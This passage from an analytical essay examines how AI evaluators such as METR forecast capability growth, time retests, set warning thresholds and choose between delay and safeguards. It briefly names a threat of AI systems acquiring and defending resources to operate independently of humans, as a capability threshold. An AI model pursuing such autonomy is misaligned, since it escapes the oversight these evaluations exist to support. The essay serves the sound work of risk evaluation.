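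Hobbhahn therefore agrees with Barnett and Thiergart that tests can't establish permanent safety, but disagrees with them about whether progress is regular enough for conditional claims to be reliable. One commenter in the same discussion proposed testing this by measuring how much new supporting software improves well-tested systems. If it rarely doubles their performance, forecasters can allow for future improvements, but if it sometimes makes a system ten times better, the error bars will be too wide to be useful. The commenter thought that nobody yet knew which was true, but that more data would settle it.

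METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a good example of a probabilistic forecast. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes. It resampled its data many times, calculated a growth rate from each sample and extended it six months ahead. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had built an equally capable system 60 days earlier. In 97.5% of the samples, the forecast time horizon for April 2026 was no more than 13 hours 25 minutes. METR judged that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short for AI systems to make AI research ten times faster, or to acquire and defend the resources to operate independently of humans.

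METR clearly stated that this forecast assumed no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computation. It also stated that the forecast relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR hadn't verified, such as that the company had shared any method known to drastically improve the system's performance. In an earlier evaluation, METR had limited its claim to systems that improved by no more than a certain amount, which made the claim partly circular. This time it limited the claim to six months, a condition anyone can check without measuring capability.

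By February 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. This suggests that the worst case wasn't very far from what a leading developer could achieve, though it isn't a direct test of the forecast, because the forecast concerned OpenAI's systems and METR had changed its set of tasks. Forecasts of research speed have also been too low. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while METR's investigation at Anthropic found a factor of about two.

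Hobbhahn seems right that evaluators can make useful probabilistic forecasts, but Barnett and Thiergart have good reason to doubt how reliable those forecasts are. A few misses can't show how often a 95% bound fails, but they suggest that forecasters should allow for faster growth than their fitted curves imply.

### When to retest

In the running example, the latest system, at x = 3, has a height of 8, four units below the threshold of 12. Suppose that growth can't exceed 3 units per generation. The curve then needs at least 4/3 of a generation to reach the threshold, and the system at x = 4 can't be higher than 11, or about 34 hours. If the growth limit holds, the developer can build one more generation and retest before any system crosses the threshold, but the forecast for x = 6 remains open.

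The retest sets a new deadline. If the system at x = 4 scores 10, as the straight line predicts, the next test has to come within 2/3 of a generation. If growth stays at 2 units per generation and the developer always waits as long as the limit allows, the waits are 4/3, 4/9, 4/27 and so on, each a third of the previous one. They add up to two generations, which brings the developer to the actual crossing at x = 5. With a new generation every six months, the fourth wait would last only nine days. METR says one of its evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks, so the developer would have to add safeguards or stop before then.

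Safeguards also take time to put in place. If the retest at x = 4 gives a score of 11, the threshold could be only a third of a generation, or two months, away. A developer that needs a year to improve its security would have to start before the retest.

Measurement error shortens the first wait. If the score of 8 comes from one measurement with a standard deviation of 1, the true height could be as high as 9.6 at 95% confidence. The safe wait is then only 0.79 generations, so a retest after a full generation could come too late. With three independent measurements averaging 8, the upper limit falls to 8.95 and the safe wait rises to 1.02 generations, just long enough for that retest. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max extended about 1.1 doublings on each side, so errors of this size are realistic. Repeated measurements won't remove an error they all share. For example, if better supporting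 software could double the system's time horizon, its true height would be 9 and the safe wait exactly one generation, even before allowing for random error.

A wrong rate limit can do more damage. A retest after one generation comes in time only if growth is less than 4 units. The limit of 3 allows for growth 50% faster than the recorded 2 units per generation. A 1.9-fold speed-up, like the one METR estimated at Anthropic, would raise growth in the example to 3.8 units. That exceeds the limit, but the system at x = 4 would reach 11.8 by the retest, just below the threshold. At the top of METR's interval, 2.8 times the old rate, growth would be 5.6 units, and the system would cross the threshold after 0.71 generations, before the retest.

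A similar margin would have failed for time horizons. METR's original estimate implied 1.7 doublings a year, so a limit 50% higher would have allowed 2.6. The later estimate in *METR Time Horizons* was tenfold growth a year, or 3.3 doublings. The retest can show that a limit was wrong, but the developer needs grounds for the limit before then. Those grounds may be hard to assess even with access to a company's private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

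The developer also has to test its newest internal system. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training its three unreleased systems between July and October. If a developer already has an untested system a third of a generation ahead of its latest tested one, only one generation of the original 4/3 remains.

Finally, the retest has to include tasks hard enough to reveal a crossing. METR has warned since May that its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, so a developer using them couldn't confirm a height of 11, let alone a crossing at 68 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks that are meant for systems at this level.

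Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated evaluators who can't afford the hardest tasks. In the simulation, the cost of a task doubles with its length, so evaluators on a tight budget drop the longest tasks first. A difficulty-weighted sum of success rates was often late to detect that models had reached a time horizon of about two weeks, or never detected it. Fitting METR's logistic curve to the remaining tasks detected it on time. But Bova had generated the results from logistic curves, so the fitted curve was certain to have the right form. Real evaluators on a tight budget would have to assume that the same curve holds for the tasks they left out.

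### Warning levels and false alarms

A developer that tests once per generation can also use the rate limit to set a warning level. Any system that scores above 9 could cross the threshold before the next test, so it should trigger safeguards or an earlier retest. If growth continues at 2 units per generation, the system at x = 4 scores 10 and triggers the warning one generation before the crossing.

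Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways such a buffer can fail. The gap between the warning sign and the dangerous capability may be smaller than expected, so the capability appears between tests. The two may also appear together, for instance because the same breakthrough causes both, which leaves no time to respond.

A buffer also produces false alarms. If growth slows to 1.2 units per unit of x after x = 3, the system at x = 4 scores 9.2 and sets off the warning, although the system at x = 6 reaches only 11.6. Noise makes false alarms more common. To allow for the error in a single measurement, the developer would have to lower the warning level from 9 to about 7.4, and the existing system, which scores 8, would already exceed it.

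Even after a company sets a warning threshold, people may disagree about whether a system has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the systems Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those systems had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

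### Decisions while the forecast is open

The developer can't always wait for a retest. Suppose it must decide now whether to commit to the system at x = 6. If the curve never falls and growth can't exceed 3 units, the identified range is 8 to 17, which includes the threshold. Suppose also that a needless delay causes a loss of 1 unit and going ahead with a dangerous system causes a loss of L units.

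Going ahead causes a loss of L if a crossing occurs, and delaying causes a loss of 1 if none occurs. A developer that minimizes its worst-case loss delays whenever L is greater than 1. A developer that minimizes its expected loss under a prior goes ahead if the probability of a crossing is no more than 1/(1 + L), which is about 9% when L is 10 and 1% when L is 100.

One forecaster might treat every average growth rate between 0 and 3 units after x = 3 as equally likely. The curve crosses the threshold by x = 6 if the average rate is at least 4/3, so this forecaster would put the probability of crossing by then at 56%. Another forecaster, who expects a severe chip shortage, might put it at 5%.

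| Decision rule | Missed danger costs 10 | Missed danger costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Delay | Delay |
| Average, 56% chance of crossing | Delay | Delay |
| Average, 5% chance of crossing | Go ahead | Delay |

The worst-case rule needs no prior, but it gives the same answer however unlikely the crossing is, as long as the family includes one curve that crosses. With an unrestricted family, it would always lead to delay. Averaging accounts for the probability of a crossing, but the four results can't show which forecaster has the better prior. For the system at x = 4, the range is 8 to 11 and both rules allow the developer to go ahead, so it is useful to split a long commitment into shorter ones and retest between them.

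The choice of confidence level also implies a judgment about how much worse a missed danger is than a needless response. In Hobbhahn's example, a developer responds once the probability of a crossing exceeds 5%, which is the best policy if a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a needless response. The 97.5% level that METR used would correspond to a ratio of 39. Kaur applies the same reasoning to red-team tests. Someone who starts with even odds and considers a missed danger 100 times as bad as a delay needs a clean result that shifts the odds a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts for a harm rate of 1%, but 92,097 for 0.01%.

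A developer can often add safeguards instead of delaying a release. OpenAI treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as highly capable in biology and released it with the same safeguards as GPT-5. Suppose that safeguards would prevent the harm, and that the loss is 10 for a missed danger, 1 for a delay and 0.1 for adding safeguards. If the chance of a crossing is 5%, going ahead without safeguards has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for going ahead with them. The forecaster who expects a chip shortage would go ahead rather than delay, but should still add the safeguards.
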